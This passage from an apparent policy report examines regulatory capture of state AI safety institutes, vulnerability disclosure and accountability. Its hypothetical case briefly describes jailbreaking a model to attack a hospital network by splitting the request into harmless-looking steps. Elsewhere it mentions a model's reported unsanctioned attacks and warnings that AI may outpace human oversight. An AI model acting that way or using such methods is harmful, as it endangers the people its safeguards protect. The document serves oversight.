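The American economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that politicians trade regulation for votes and campaign money. In return, an industry can get subsidies, fixed prices and protection from new competitors. Companies are well placed to make this trade because they are few and each has a lot at stake.

Suppose a safety rule would cost three developers £100 million each and give 60 million people a benefit worth £10 each. The public would gain £600 million, twice what the companies would lose. But each company could sensibly spend millions fighting the rule, while hardly anyone would give up a weekend to defend £10. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) quotes Stigler's conclusion that, as a rule, "regulation is acquired by the industry". One of Stigler's examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which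 had not allowed any new major airline to start since it was created in 1938.

In 2010 the law professor Wendy Wagner described a quieter method, which she called information capture. American agencies have to consider the comments they receive on a proposed rule, and companies face no penalty for sending too much. A company with many experts can submit thousands of pages of technical argument. Officials spend their time answering it, and groups with fewer experts eventually give up. The final rule then reflects points that only the company had the resources to argue, even if everything it submitted was true.

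James Kwak, another law professor, argued that before the 2008 crisis many American financial regulators had come to see finance as bankers did. He called this cultural capture. People tend to accept the views of those they identify with, look up to or know socially. A regulator choosing between two uncertain forecasts might prefer the one from a brilliant banker she had met at a conference, while sincerely believing she was serving the public.

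### Routes into a body that cannot regulate

Stigler's model fits a state AI safety body poorly, because a body that issues no licences can't keep new developers out of the market. Technology companies have also rarely lobbied for such barriers in recent decades, according to *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The paper warns that other groups whose incomes AI threatens, such as lawyers and media companies, could try to sway a central AI regulator too. Dickinson expects large technology companies to shape any new rules, and would rather rely on general law, such as the right to sue for harm. A safety body might still be useful under that approach, because a court deciding whether a developer was negligent needs evidence from somebody other than the developer.

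A body without regulatory power still has things that developers want. Its testers find faults that a company might otherwise pay consultants to find. They choose which dangers to look for and how bluntly to describe them, and they advise ministers on whether the country needs a law. A developer that controls the testers' information, or that they admire, could influence their testing, their reports and their advice.

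A developer could also benefit from officials' wish to stay on good terms with it. TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) reports that in 2023 British officials asked the leading developers for their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The companies refused, partly because other governments would then ask for the same. Officials found that they could run their planned tests through a chat interface, so they dropped the request and privately conceded that it had been a mistake. They decided that keeping the companies friendly mattered far more. For their part, the companies agreed not to keep logs of the government's tests. Geoffrey Irving, the UK institute's chief scientist, told TIME that his staff wanted "to preserve our relationships with labs" and that this was hard to avoid in a voluntary system. He also said he would ask for weights again,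 "more intensely", if his team needed them.

*Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) argues that evaluation itself can help companies avoid regulation. In 2024 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote of a Californian safety bill that the immaturity of evaluation science "is a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". OpenAI had suggested in 2023 that governments should help the science mature. If legislators accept Amodei's reasoning, companies will go without a law for the years a state body spends improving its tests.

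Yew and Judge analysed public statements and their possible legal effects. They did not measure whether any legislature had changed its plans, and they do not claim that evaluations are useless. Amodei may well be right about the science, since the UK institute gives much the same reason for refusing to call any model safe. But "too early" needs an end date, which a safety body can supply by stating in advance which test results would justify a law. In January 2025 the institute was working on such thresholds, at which governments might impose stricter rules.

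### What counts as proof

People often allege capture when they simply dislike a decision. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, the editors of *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), therefore wanted accusers to show three things:

1. a stated account of the public interest, which others can challenge
2. a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's
3. action by the industry that it intended to cause the shift, and that could plausibly have done so.

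Close contact with developers doesn't by itself show that a safety body serves them. Daily calls between testers and a developer's engineers give the developer a chance to influence the results, but they may also help it fix faults quickly. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* treats the US centre's 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI as a sign that the companies had persuaded the government to let industry expertise lead. The agreements alone can't prove that. A critic would have to identify a test that the centre dropped or a finding that it softened, and then show that one of the companies played a part in the change.

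The British decision to drop work on bias comes closer to meeting the standard, because it reversed a priority that ministers had stated in 2023. Developers presumably welcome less scrutiny, but nobody has produced evidence that any of them asked for the change. The agreement with Anthropic on the day of the renaming is a reason to look for such evidence, but it doesn't show that a developer asked for the change.

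The companies certainly intended to stop the government from getting their weights. That case fails instead because the public probably lost little. The planned tests went ahead, and every extra copy of the weights would have been another target for thieves.

Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), define capture more loosely, as any policy outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence on policymakers. Their definition includes cultural capture, which may happen without anyone planning it. Suppose a tester admires a developer's engineers and gives their model the benefit of the doubt. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, the company has not captured her unless it set out to win her over. That standard is right for a public accusation, which could end a career, but it is far too strict for deciding when to introduce safeguards,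 because a body that waited for proof of intent might spend years giving ministers bad advice.

Carpenter and Moss also distinguished strong capture, in which the public would be better off without the agency, from weak capture, in which the agency still does more good than harm. A weakly captured agency is worth repairing, but a developer that wanted to get rid of its testers could exploit any confusion between the two. Wei and colleagues note that companies sometimes make accusations of capture that seem self-serving.

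### Studies of influence on AI policy

In early 2024 Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews with experts on AI policy, including congressional staff, academics and think-tank researchers. None of them worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time. The table lists the channels of influence that came up most often, with an example of how each could affect a safety body.

| Channel | Interviews (of 17) | Possible effect on a safety body |
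|---|---:|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 | Developers suggest which dangers deserve a test |
| Advocacy | 13 | Officials hear the companies' case at private meetings and dinners |
| Academia | 10 | Developers fund the professors who advise the body |
| Managing information | 9 | Developers withhold the records that would explain a result |
| Status | 7 | Testers defer to famous engineers |
| Media | 7 | Sponsored articles praise developers' own safety work |

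Only one expert mentioned companies overwhelming officials with information, as in Wagner's theory. AI companies seem to gain more by withholding it. Most interviewees worried about weak rules or none at all, and only three discussed companies using AI policy against competitors. Most also did not believe companies had already captured American AI policy.

The sample was small and not random, and the counts record which channels experts thought important, not how well those channels work. But a former congressional staffer's remark that companies preferred to fight "in the technical weeds", where they know more than anyone else, bears directly on safety bodies. A state body with a hundred technical staff can contest the companies' technical arguments, which is one of the best protections against capture that a government can buy.

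*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 mechanisms of capture and identifies 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. Most often, companies shaped the public debate or got round existing laws, and the most common justification was that regulation stifles innovation. The articles date from around the negotiations over the EU's AI Act and three global AI summits, when lobbying was probably heavier than usual. The researchers say the study does not measure how much capture occurs.

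*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) tests information capture more directly. The researchers collected 2,664 substantial public comments on 40 American proposals and requests for information about AI, and used language models to extract the sources each comment cited. In comments of equal length, businesses supplied less evidence than other groups, while universities, governments and civil society cited more research and law. This counts against the idea that companies overwhelm officials with technical studies, at least in public comments. The method cannot cover private meetings or undisclosed test results.

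In *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture* (2025), the philosopher Thomas Metcalf warned that AI safety rules are prone to capture. His warning is a good reason for caution, but like Yew and Judge's argument, it concerns what could happen. The other studies document many attempts to influence policy but offer little evidence of how often they succeeded, and none examined a state AI safety body.

### Recruits, leavers and outside money

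Both bodies have relied on people from the companies they test. Irving worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before he joined the UK institute, and Jade Leung, now its vice-chair, came from OpenAI. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, had invested in AI companies, including Anthropic, before he took charge of its predecessor in 2023. He and the government agreed on steps to manage the conflict of interest. In 2024 the US centre made Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, its head of AI safety.

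People have moved the other way too. Elizabeth Kelly, the US centre's first director, left in early 2025 and joined Anthropic. Rishi Sunak, who founded the UK institute as prime minister, became an adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft that October. The government's appointments watchdog told him not to lobby ministers for two years after leaving office, and he said he would give the pay to charity.

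Research on other agencies suggests that such moves can have opposite effects. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in 2018 that American patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them. But a 2015 study of lawyers at the US financial regulator, led by Ed deHaan, found that those who later joined private law firms had generally enforced the law more aggressively, perhaps to show their skill. An AI tester who hopes for a job at a developer also has a reason to find impressive faults, but much less reason to embarrass the company by discussing them publicly. A body should therefore watch for staff who test well but are reluctant to criticize developers in public.

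The temptation to favour developers is large because they pay far more than the £145,000 maximum for most of the institute's technical staff. Staff who used to work for a developer may also still own shares in it. If a tester held £2 million of stock in her old company and a damning report cut its value by 1%, she would lose £20,000. A register of staff members' former employers, shareholdings and current job talks would let outsiders judge these conflicts, but only selling the shares would remove the conflict they create. According to the Bloomberg column in Mint, the institute's staff sign strict non-disclosure agreements, so colleagues can't easily speak out about a softened report.

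The institute's founders planned to borrow staff from companies, which creates a sharper conflict of interest than hiring them does, because borrowed employees expect to go back. They should not test their own employer's models. Nor should they test its rivals' models, since they could learn trade secrets or profit from a harsh verdict.

Joint grants carry a similar risk for researchers outside government. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft help fund the institute's alignment grants. An academic who needs the money may avoid a project that would embarrass a funder, even if no company objects to one. The institute could accept company money only for a common pool, choose the projects without the companies, and pay for the most critical work entirely from public funds.

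### The argument from expertise

Defenders of these arrangements reply that most of the people who understand frontier models have worked for the companies that build them. One person interviewed by Wei and colleagues compared AI to nuclear energy in the 1950s, when few credible experts were independent of the industry. A body that refused to hire people with industry ties would have to rely on amateurs, whom a developer could easily mislead. Irving admitted in January 2025 that some experiments were possible only inside the companies.

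This is a strong argument for recruiting from developers to study how models work inside or how their safeguards fail, but a weaker one for recruiting from them for the rest of the body's research. A trial of whether chatbots help novices in a laboratory needs biologists and statisticians, and a study of emotional dependence needs psychologists. Former employees are also not necessarily loyal to their old companies. According to the column in Mint, many of the institute's workers share the safety worries that drove Jacob Coxon to leave Anthropic and speak out, and many want more government intervention.

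Staff who used to work for AI developers may still hold those companies' assumptions, for example that the most advanced models always deserve the most attention. A director could reduce this risk by never letting former employees of one developer form a majority of any team, and by asking an outsider to argue against each team's choice of topics.

### Boeing's checks on its own aircraft

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) relied on the argument from expertise for decades. It had too few engineers to examine every part of an airliner, so it authorised some of the manufacturers' employees to do this on its behalf. From 2009 Boeing managed its authorised employees itself. Eventually a few dozen FAA staff oversaw about 1,500 of these employees. An FAA official told the New York Times that by 2018 the company was certifying 96% of its own work.

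In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people. On both flights, software that relied on a single faulty sensor repeatedly pushed the nose down. A House of Representatives committee later found that some authorised employees had known of safety problems and not told the FAA. In a 2012 simulation, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to the software and judged the result catastrophic. When Boeing surveyed its authorised employees in 2016, 39% of those who replied said they had felt undue pressure, and 29% feared the consequences of reporting it.

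Delegation also made the FAA less able to supervise. As it handed over more work, its engineers knew less about the new aircraft and found it harder to tell which checks they should have kept. An AI safety body that relied on developers' test results could lose its expertise in the same way.

It is less clear whether the FAA was captured. Boeing lobbied for a law that expanded delegation, but Congress passed it in October 2018, more than a year after the FAA had approved the aircraft, so that law can't explain the approval. Some of the failure was due to deception, which can happen even when a regulator is honest and independent. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge that two of its pilots had misled the FAA about the software.

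A government-appointed expert committee concluded in 2020 that delegation worked well enough to keep. The FAA's acting head had told senators in 2019 that doing all the work in-house would require about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. Congress kept delegation but required the FAA to approve authorised employees individually, and introduced penalties for managers who interfered with them.

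A safety body can't repeat every test a developer runs, but it can repeat a random sample. If a developer had misreported 10% of its tests, a body that repeated 20 of them at random would have an 88% chance of catching at least one false result. The body should always run its own tests of new and dangerous abilities, where a developer's mistakes would do the most harm.

### Industry fees at the medicines regulator

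In 1992 Congress allowed the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to charge drug companies for reviews, and in return the agency accepted deadlines. It hired more reviewers, and the median approval time for standard new drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001. By 2025 a company paid more than $4 million to submit a full application, whether or not the FDA approved the drug, and industry fees funded roughly two-thirds of the agency's work on medicines.

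Critics feared that FDA reviewers would become lenient towards the companies that paid them. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues reported that drugs approved in the last two months before a review deadline were several times as likely as others to later leave the market for safety reasons. FDA officials disputed the data, and Carpenter's team stood by a corrected version of the finding. But the problem the researchers described came from the deadlines, and reviewers might have rushed just as much if taxpayers had paid.

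Congress's auditors found little overall change in the share of new drugs that companies withdrew for safety reasons, which was 3.1% for drugs approved in the eight years before the fees and 3.5% for those approved in the eight years after. The fees did much more good than harm according to 2008 estimates by Tomas Philipson and colleagues, in which faster approval saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life and unsafe drugs took at most 56,000.

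The companies' influence is easier to see in what the fees paid for. The FDA negotiates its performance goals with the industry every five years. For the first ten years of the fees, the law barred it from spending them on monitoring drugs already on sale. The money therefore sped up the work companies wanted, while the search for dangerous side effects depended on other funds.

A government that wanted developers to pay for AI safety testing could set a levy in law and collect it through the tax system, so that developers could not bargain over which risks their money went towards. The UK institute's £66 million would be only 0.2% of the sales of an industry that sold £30 billion a year. But if the body received the proceeds of a levy on sales, its budget would grow with the industry, so parliament should set the budget separately from the receipts.

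### Safeguards and how they fail

| Safeguard | Main cost | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling-off period before joining a developer | Pay for people who aren't working, and fewer recruits | Leavers join a lobbying firm or evaluator that a developer pays |
| Recusal from tests of a former employer's models | Fewer experts for each test | Managers grant an exception for every important model |
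| Public funding | Taxpayers' money, and exposure to budget cuts | Free computing time and borrowed staff from developers fill the gaps |
| Rival evaluators | Duplicated tests, and more people with access to dangerous models | The evaluators share staff and funders and never disagree |
| Outside reviewers | Security clearances and slower reports | Reviewers see only finished reports and never force a correction |

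The institute can afford to pay staff during a cooling-off period, but they could still lose a lot of money by waiting. If 20 people a year left for developers and the institute paid each of them £72,500, half a year's salary at the top rate, to wait six months, the total would be £1.45 million, or about 2% of its budget. But someone with an offer of three times that salary from a developer would lose £145,000 by waiting, so some good candidates would never join the institute. Long waits therefore make sense only for people who decide what to test or report.

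Recusal works well in a large organisation. If 30 of 100 technical staff came from three developers, ten from each, only ten would have to sit out any one test. In a cyber team of five with three former OpenAI employees, the same rule would leave two people to test OpenAI's next model. The institute could then borrow testers from an allied government. A director should record every exception, because the rule no longer applies in practice if managers make an exception each time.

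A second evaluator helps only if it is likely to make different mistakes. If two evaluators each miss a serious fault 30% of the time, and their errors are unrelated, both will miss it only 9% of the time. If they use the same tools and have the same blind spots, the figure could stay close to 30%. According to Kalkar and colleagues, California created an official designation in September 2026 for private evaluators that prove their expertise and independence, but did not require developers to use them. Developers could therefore choose the evaluator they expected to be most lenient. A government could instead assign evaluators at random, as some courts assign judges.

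Birhane and colleagues suggest borrowing binding rules on contact between government and industry from campaigns against tobacco, drug and oil companies. A safety body can adopt some of these rules, such as recording every meeting with a developer. But it can't keep as much distance from developers as health officials keep from tobacco companies. Anyone can buy a cigarette to test, but only the developer can supply an unreleased model without its safeguards.

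Cultural capture is the hardest kind to prevent, and many of the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed thought targeted remedies would not work. Outside reviewers could at least look for its effects by comparing the draft of each report with the version staff completed after the developer commented on it, and asking for the evidence behind every change. Some changes would correct errors. But if nearly all the changes made the findings milder, and the testers couldn't explain why, the reviewers should ask people who had never worked for a developer to repeat the tests.

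## Deciding what to publish

Taxpayers pay for a safety body's findings and live with the risks it studies, so they have a strong claim to know what it learns. But some findings would help an attacker or reveal a developer's trade secrets, and a developer that dislikes a report may refuse to hand over its next model.

These reasons do not all justify the same amount of secrecy. The risk of an attack can justify withholding a method for as long as the method works. Protecting a trade secret can justify leaving out, for example, a filter's design, but not the fact that the filter failed. Fear of losing access is the weakest reason, because if it justified secrecy, a developer could suppress any finding by threatening to leave. Publication also doesn't always end cooperation. OpenAI let the UK institute test GPT-6.2 Astra even after the institute had reported the earlier version's unsanctioned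 attacks.

### Who hears of a finding, and when

A body can widen the audience for a finding in five steps:

1. the developer, which can repair the model
2. other agencies of the same government, such as cyber defenders and the police, which can protect likely victims
3. allied governments, which have their own people to protect
4. members of parliament, in confidence, who can ask whether ministers acted
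5. everyone.

A workable rule is that each finding moves to the next audience by a fixed date unless a named official gives a written reason to hold it back. The reason should expire after 90 days, so that the official has to renew it or release the finding. The official should ask what the wider audience could do with the information. Hospital managers who learn that a new model can break into networks like theirs can bring forward their security updates without seeing the commands the model typed.

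The rule is easier to apply if staff divide a finding into parts. The body can usually tell everyone that a weakness exists, and what kind of harm it could cause, on the day the model goes on sale. It may never share the exact text that triggers the weakness with anyone except the developer and a few reviewers with security clearance. If criminals are already using the weakness, the body should warn every audience at once.

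Governments often tell allies things they keep from their own legislators. This may suit the intelligence services, but members of parliament, unlike foreign officials, are responsible for the safety body. The body's mandate could require it to inform both on the same date.

### Deadlines in computer security

Computer security researchers have faced this conflict for decades. If they publish a flaw immediately, criminals can exploit it before the software's maker fixes it. If they tell only the maker, it may do nothing, since it won't lose customers over a flaw they don't know about. Many researchers now practise coordinated disclosure, which means telling the maker first and publishing after a fixed period, even if the fix isn't finished.

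The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University normally gives software makers 45 days to repair a flaw before making it public. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, allows 90 days, or seven if attackers are already exploiting the flaw. When a maker meets the 90-day deadline, the team usually waits another 30 days before publishing technical details, so that users can install the repair. In 2025 it also began announcing, about a week after reporting a flaw, which product was affected and when the deadline would expire. These announcements alert the public to a problem while giving attackers very little information about how to exploit it.

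Deadlines are useful because other people may find the same flaw. If there is a 2% chance each week that a criminal will discover it independently, the chance is about 23% over 13 weeks and 65% over a year. Waiting indefinitely is therefore dangerous, though publishing the method on the first day would be worse.

### Where AI models differ from software

Software makers can often remove a flaw by changing a few lines of code. AI models are harder to fix, because a developer that blocks one wording of a harmful request may find that another works, and nobody knows how to remove every such weakness. AISI reported finding vulnerabilities in every system it tested for its Frontier AI Trends Report. A deadline that forced testers to publish their methods could therefore reveal a method that still works. For AI models, the safety body should have to announce the problem by the deadline and explain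 any continued secrecy, while keeping the method private.

A developer that runs a model on its own computers can repair it for all its customers on the same day, which is faster than waiting for millions of people to update their software. But nobody can recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. If testers find a serious weakness in one, they need to warn the people it might harm, because the developer can do little.

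Some findings concern what a model can do rather than a flaw in it. A model that is very good at finding weaknesses in software may be working exactly as its developer intended. Telling the developer first gives it a chance to restrict access, but banks and hospitals have to repair their own systems, and they can't prepare while the finding is kept secret.

If an attack on one company's model might also work on its rivals' models, the body should warn the rivals too, without revealing whose model it tested first. Unlike most software researchers, a safety body may need the same developer's permission to test again next month. It should therefore agree the publication timetable before testing starts and apply it to every developer, so that no company can claim it was singled out.

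### A weakness found before release

Imagine that a developer plans to release a model on 1 June. On 4 May, testers discover that they can get it to attack a simulated hospital network by splitting the request into harmless-looking steps. The method works in 40 of 50 attempts.

| Date | What the body does | Who may object | What the public hears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 May | Sends the developer the full method and test records | Intelligence officials who would like to use the weakness | Nothing |
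| 7 May | Warns the cyber-defence agency and the health service, without the method | The developer, which fears a leak | Nothing |
| 14 May | Tells allied testers and a parliamentary committee in confidence, and warns any rival whose model has the same weakness | The developer, which doesn't want rivals to learn of its problem | Nothing |
| 25 May | Tests the repaired model again and advises on whether to delay the release | The developer, which would lose sales | Nothing |
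| 1 June | Publishes a short notice as the model goes on sale | The developer, and ministers who want people to adopt AI | The kind of weakness, how serious it was and whether the repair worked |
| 30 August | Publishes its results | Security officials, if the method still works | The number of attempts, the success rates, the dates and the developer's response |

Silence before 1 June is reasonable if nobody outside the company can use the model, and an earlier announcement would reveal an unreleased product. The committee can still ask ministers whether they pressed for a delay.

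The repair in this example reduces the successes from 40 in 50 attempts to 6 in 50, or 12%. That sounds reassuring, but if each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries ten times has about a 72% chance of succeeding at least once. The body should not let the developer describe the weakness as "fixed". It could publish a notice like this:

> We found a way to make this model attack a hospital's computer network despite its safeguards. The developer's fix has made the method much less reliable but has not stopped it. Hospitals should not count on these safeguards and should install security updates promptly. We will publish our test results by 30 August.

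The notice tells a hospital what to do without giving an attacker instructions. It does reveal that the model has an exploitable weakness, which may encourage some people to look for it. This is a real drawback, but most attackers will assume that any new model has such a weakness.

If the developer postpones the release, the body can delay its notice too, but not indefinitely, because the company's own staff may already be using the model for important work. The body could set a deadline of 2 August, 90 days after the discovery, for publishing at least a general warning that doesn't name the product.

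### What the UK institute publishes

The institute has become more willing to name the models it tests. In its May 2024 update, AISI (2024) reported that every model it had tested was "highly vulnerable" to basic attacks on its safeguards, but did not name the models. A company choosing a chatbot could learn to be careful, but not which product to avoid. By then the institute had also tested a frontier model before its release, and it promised to share more about such tests "in due course".

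By July 2026 AISI was publishing results for named open-weight models, including GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, in a study of their cyber abilities. Its later reports on OpenAI's models also named the models. This is a clear improvement, because a buyer can act on a result about a named product.

The Frontier AI Trends Report is AISI's first public overview of how the most advanced AI systems are evolving. It reports that, for one category of malicious request, experts needed 40 times as much effort to break one model's safeguards as those of another model released six months earlier. This shows the public that safeguards can improve without revealing how to break them. But the public waited two years for the report, which is a long time for a technology that changes every few months.

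Some findings reach the public through the developers. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable both list several vulnerabilities found by the British testers, and none found by the American centre. Readers at least learn that someone outside the company examined the model. But the company chooses what to include and how to word it, and a finding it omits may never be published. The institute could publish its own one-page list on the same day as the developer's report, giving the number of vulnerabilities it reported and the number the developer fixed.

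Those reports include no American findings, and the reason is unclear. The centre may have found fewer weaknesses, or the companies may have agreed not to mention them. A public list from each testing body would settle the question.

The government has also shown that it can warn people without giving operational detail. In April 2026 the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, and the Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis warned business leaders in a letter that AI models were becoming able to do work that had required rare expertise, such as finding weaknesses in software. Kendall and Jarvis (2026), in *AI cyber threats*, told companies they had to change how they responded. techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026) connects the warning to the institute's finding that Mythos was substantially better at cyberattacks than any model it had tested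 before.

The public knows less about what the institute holds back, and its staff can reveal little. They are bound by non-disclosure agreements and, as civil servants, by the Official Secrets Act 1989. The Act criminalises some damaging disclosures about security, defence and crime, and it has no public-interest defence. British whistleblowing law does not protect a disclosure that is itself a crime. These rules are sensible for information such as instructions for making a nerve agent. But a tester who thinks a director has softened a report to please a developer needs a safe way to complain, so the mandate should name someone outside the institute who can hear the complaint and see the secret evidence.

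### The American halt

CAISI, the American centre, used to publish evaluations of named models, especially Chinese ones. In November 2025, for example, it evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking and concluded that the model was the most capable from China at its release but trailed the leading American ones.

This changed in June 2026, when officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told the centre to stop publishing its assessments while the government implemented an executive order that Trump had signed the week before. This account comes from *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times based on unnamed sources. According to the report, the centre kept testing models and sharing its results within the government. White House officials had already told it in May to take down its announcement of that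 month's testing agreements.

The order made part of the work secret. According to Ted Budd, a Republican senator, the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency were to create a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. The NSA's director would decide when to share the assessments with developers and researchers. In a letter of 30 June, included in his office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), Budd asked for the centre to publish again "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that the centre's work on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models.

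Despite the halt, the joint British and American test of Kimi K3 appeared in July as *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with China, wrote to Howard Lutnick on 13 August that CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing results on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models (Khanna, 2026). Under Trump's own AI Action Plan, CAISI was supposed to study these and publish "as appropriate". Khanna asked for the specific justification for blocking the reports and set a deadline of 1 September.

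The only explanation came from the unnamed sources, who said the halt would last while officials put the order into effect. When the Journal asked about the halt, a White House spokeswoman said the administration was "working closely together" and praised Cairncross. Some officials thought Cairncross wanted more control over testing. By 8 November the centre had still not resumed, and the White House did not answer specific questions about it, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

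The administration was just as guarded about its new rules for testing. It finished a framework for voluntary reviews by its August deadline, but Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports that it would not say whether it would publish the framework. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September. The government then declined to hand over key documents about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

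Officials could have made a case for some of this secrecy. Criminals could use a public ranking of models by hacking ability to choose which one to misuse or steal. The same reasoning might explain why officials allowed the report on Kimi K3, since anyone would soon be able to download and test that model. But it does not justify withholding results on propaganda or a description of how the government reviews models. The secrecy also leaves American customers with public warnings about Chinese products and hardly any about the American products they are more likely to use. If officials believed the halt was temporary, they could have announced an end date.

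### The letter of November 2026

The UK institute's four-page warning letter to Burnham came from its directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell. They wrote that they "believe, though remain highly uncertain" that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. According to 10 Downing Street, Burnham himself asked the institute to publish the letter. He read its conclusion to the Liaison Committee, the MPs who chair the House of Commons committees.

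They were concerned that companies were using AI to build the next generation of AI. The evidence, which Inc. Russia describes in detail, came from three years of the institute's research and from data that OpenAI, Anthropic and independent organisations had shared. In August, Claude did most of the work on 26% of Anthropic's research tasks under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The average OpenAI researcher was managing AI agents that did nearly six working days of work each day, up from about half a day at the start of the year. If AI systems write more code than people can check, companies will have to have other AI systems check it, and any mistakes those systems miss could affect later models.

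The directors also gave reasons for doubt. Progress could be slowed by shortages of computing power and training data, or by AI's difficulty in interpreting ambiguous results. Many of the figures were the developers' own estimates, which is a serious limitation because a developer may want investors to believe that its models are speeding up its research. If Burnham had read out only the conclusion, nobody outside government could have seen how much it depended on the developers' figures.

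The letter also warns that developers increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before releasing them, and may never release some of them. A disclosure rule that starts only when a product goes on sale would miss these models, so the outer limit in the hospital example matters.

Burnham deserves some credit for releasing the letter, because voters can now quote it at him if he fails to act. Openness also hurt him politically, with Tom Ough commenting in The Week that it "reflects poorly" on Burnham to have taken so long. But the letter helped him too. A cyberattack had just disrupted the Department for Work and Pensions, and he was about to announce his international compact and a new Cabinet committee on AI, so a frightening letter from experts made both measures look necessary.

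A better test of the institute's openness would be a letter that embarrassed the government, such as a warning that a model already used in public services was unsafe. The British public learned of the November warning because the prime minister asked for it to be published, and he is not obliged to do the same with the next one. A mandate could require the institute to publish every formal warning to ministers within 30 days, after removing dangerous details, and to announce the existence of any warning it had to withhold for longer.

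### Alarm, misuse and silence

Burnham told the committee that the outlook was not "all doom" and that he did not want to be alarmist, according to The Straits Times. He had reason to worry about how people would take the news, because warnings tend to lose their qualifications as they spread. ITPro's headline, *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, kept the word "could" but left out the directors' statement that they were highly uncertain. The following day Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, advised people to open a second bank account in case of cyberattacks. The advice was practical but probably frightened some people more than the letter had.

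A safety body can reduce needless alarm by stating its uncertainty in the first sentence and telling readers what they can do. It should not try to prevent all alarm, because some alarm is appropriate when a danger is serious and may persuade a minister to act. Officials who suppress a warning to keep people calm also risk a much worse loss of trust when the danger becomes obvious.

The objection about misuse is stronger, but it concerns methods, so it gives no reason to hide how many AI models a body tested, how many weaknesses it reported or how long developers took to repair them. The Associated Press points out that the American road safety agency crashes cars into walls and shares the results so drivers can compare cars before they buy. AI findings can sometimes help an attacker, whereas crash data doesn't help anyone cause an accident, so an AI safety body will always have to withhold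 more than a car tester does.

If a state safety body publishes nothing, even for good security reasons, outsiders can't tell whether it is doing excellent work or sitting idle, or whether it found no problems or officials buried the ones it found. Good news from it would therefore not reassure anyone paying attention.

A quarterly count would let outsiders monitor how much a safety body withholds without seeing the withheld findings. A body might report that it had found 40 weaknesses, that developers had repaired 25 and that officials were still withholding 10 findings past their deadlines. Members of parliament could ask about those 10. If the number withheld rose each quarter while the written reasons stayed the same, they would have good grounds to suspect that officials were extending the secrecy without reviewing it.

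## Deciding whom the body answers to

A quarterly count of withheld findings is useful only if somebody can make the body explain it. But anyone with that power may also press the body to change its findings, so whoever writes the mandate has to decide who should have the power and what its limits should be.

### Independence from developers and from ministers

Suppose the UK institute finds that a chatbot for benefit claimants often gives disabled people wrong advice. The developer and the minister who bought the chatbot would both like the finding to stay private. Cooling-off periods and a ban on company money help protect the testers from the developer, but not from the minister, whose government pays them and may choose their next director.

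A body can also be independent of ministers and still serve developers. For example, a foundation with its own endowment could ignore politicians, but its staff might still let friends at an AI company edit their reports.

Making the body completely independent of politicians would be a mistake, however. Choosing whose interests come first is a political decision, and voters can remove a minister who makes it badly, but they can't remove a scientist. The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee took this view in November 2026, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. It wanted ministers to decide what risks society should accept, and the institute to supply the technical evidence.

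Ministers often want a particular result from a safety test. A government may be about to fight an election, sign a trade deal or announce a developer's new offices, and a bad result would spoil any of these.

Britain has divided responsibility for monetary policy since the late 1990s. Ministers set the inflation target, and the Bank of England chooses the interest rate it thinks will meet that target. In extreme economic circumstances the Treasury can give the Bank orders, but it must put them before Parliament, and they lapse after 28 days unless both Houses approve. Ministers could likewise set an AI safety body's priorities in writing and leave its staff to choose the tests, interpret the results and publish them under agreed rules. A minister who wanted to stop a project would have to do so in a published letter. The comparison is imperfect because AI risk, unlike inflation, isn't a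 single number, so the body's staff would have more room for judgement than the Bank's do.

Rost uses the political scientist Mark Bovens' account of accountability, which requires that outsiders can observe what the agent does, that a competent forum can make it justify its conduct, and that the forum can impose consequences. Bodies often meet only the first two conditions. A parliamentary committee may read the institute's reports and question its director, but if the minister ignores the committee's criticism, the institute does not have to change anything.

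### Four legal forms

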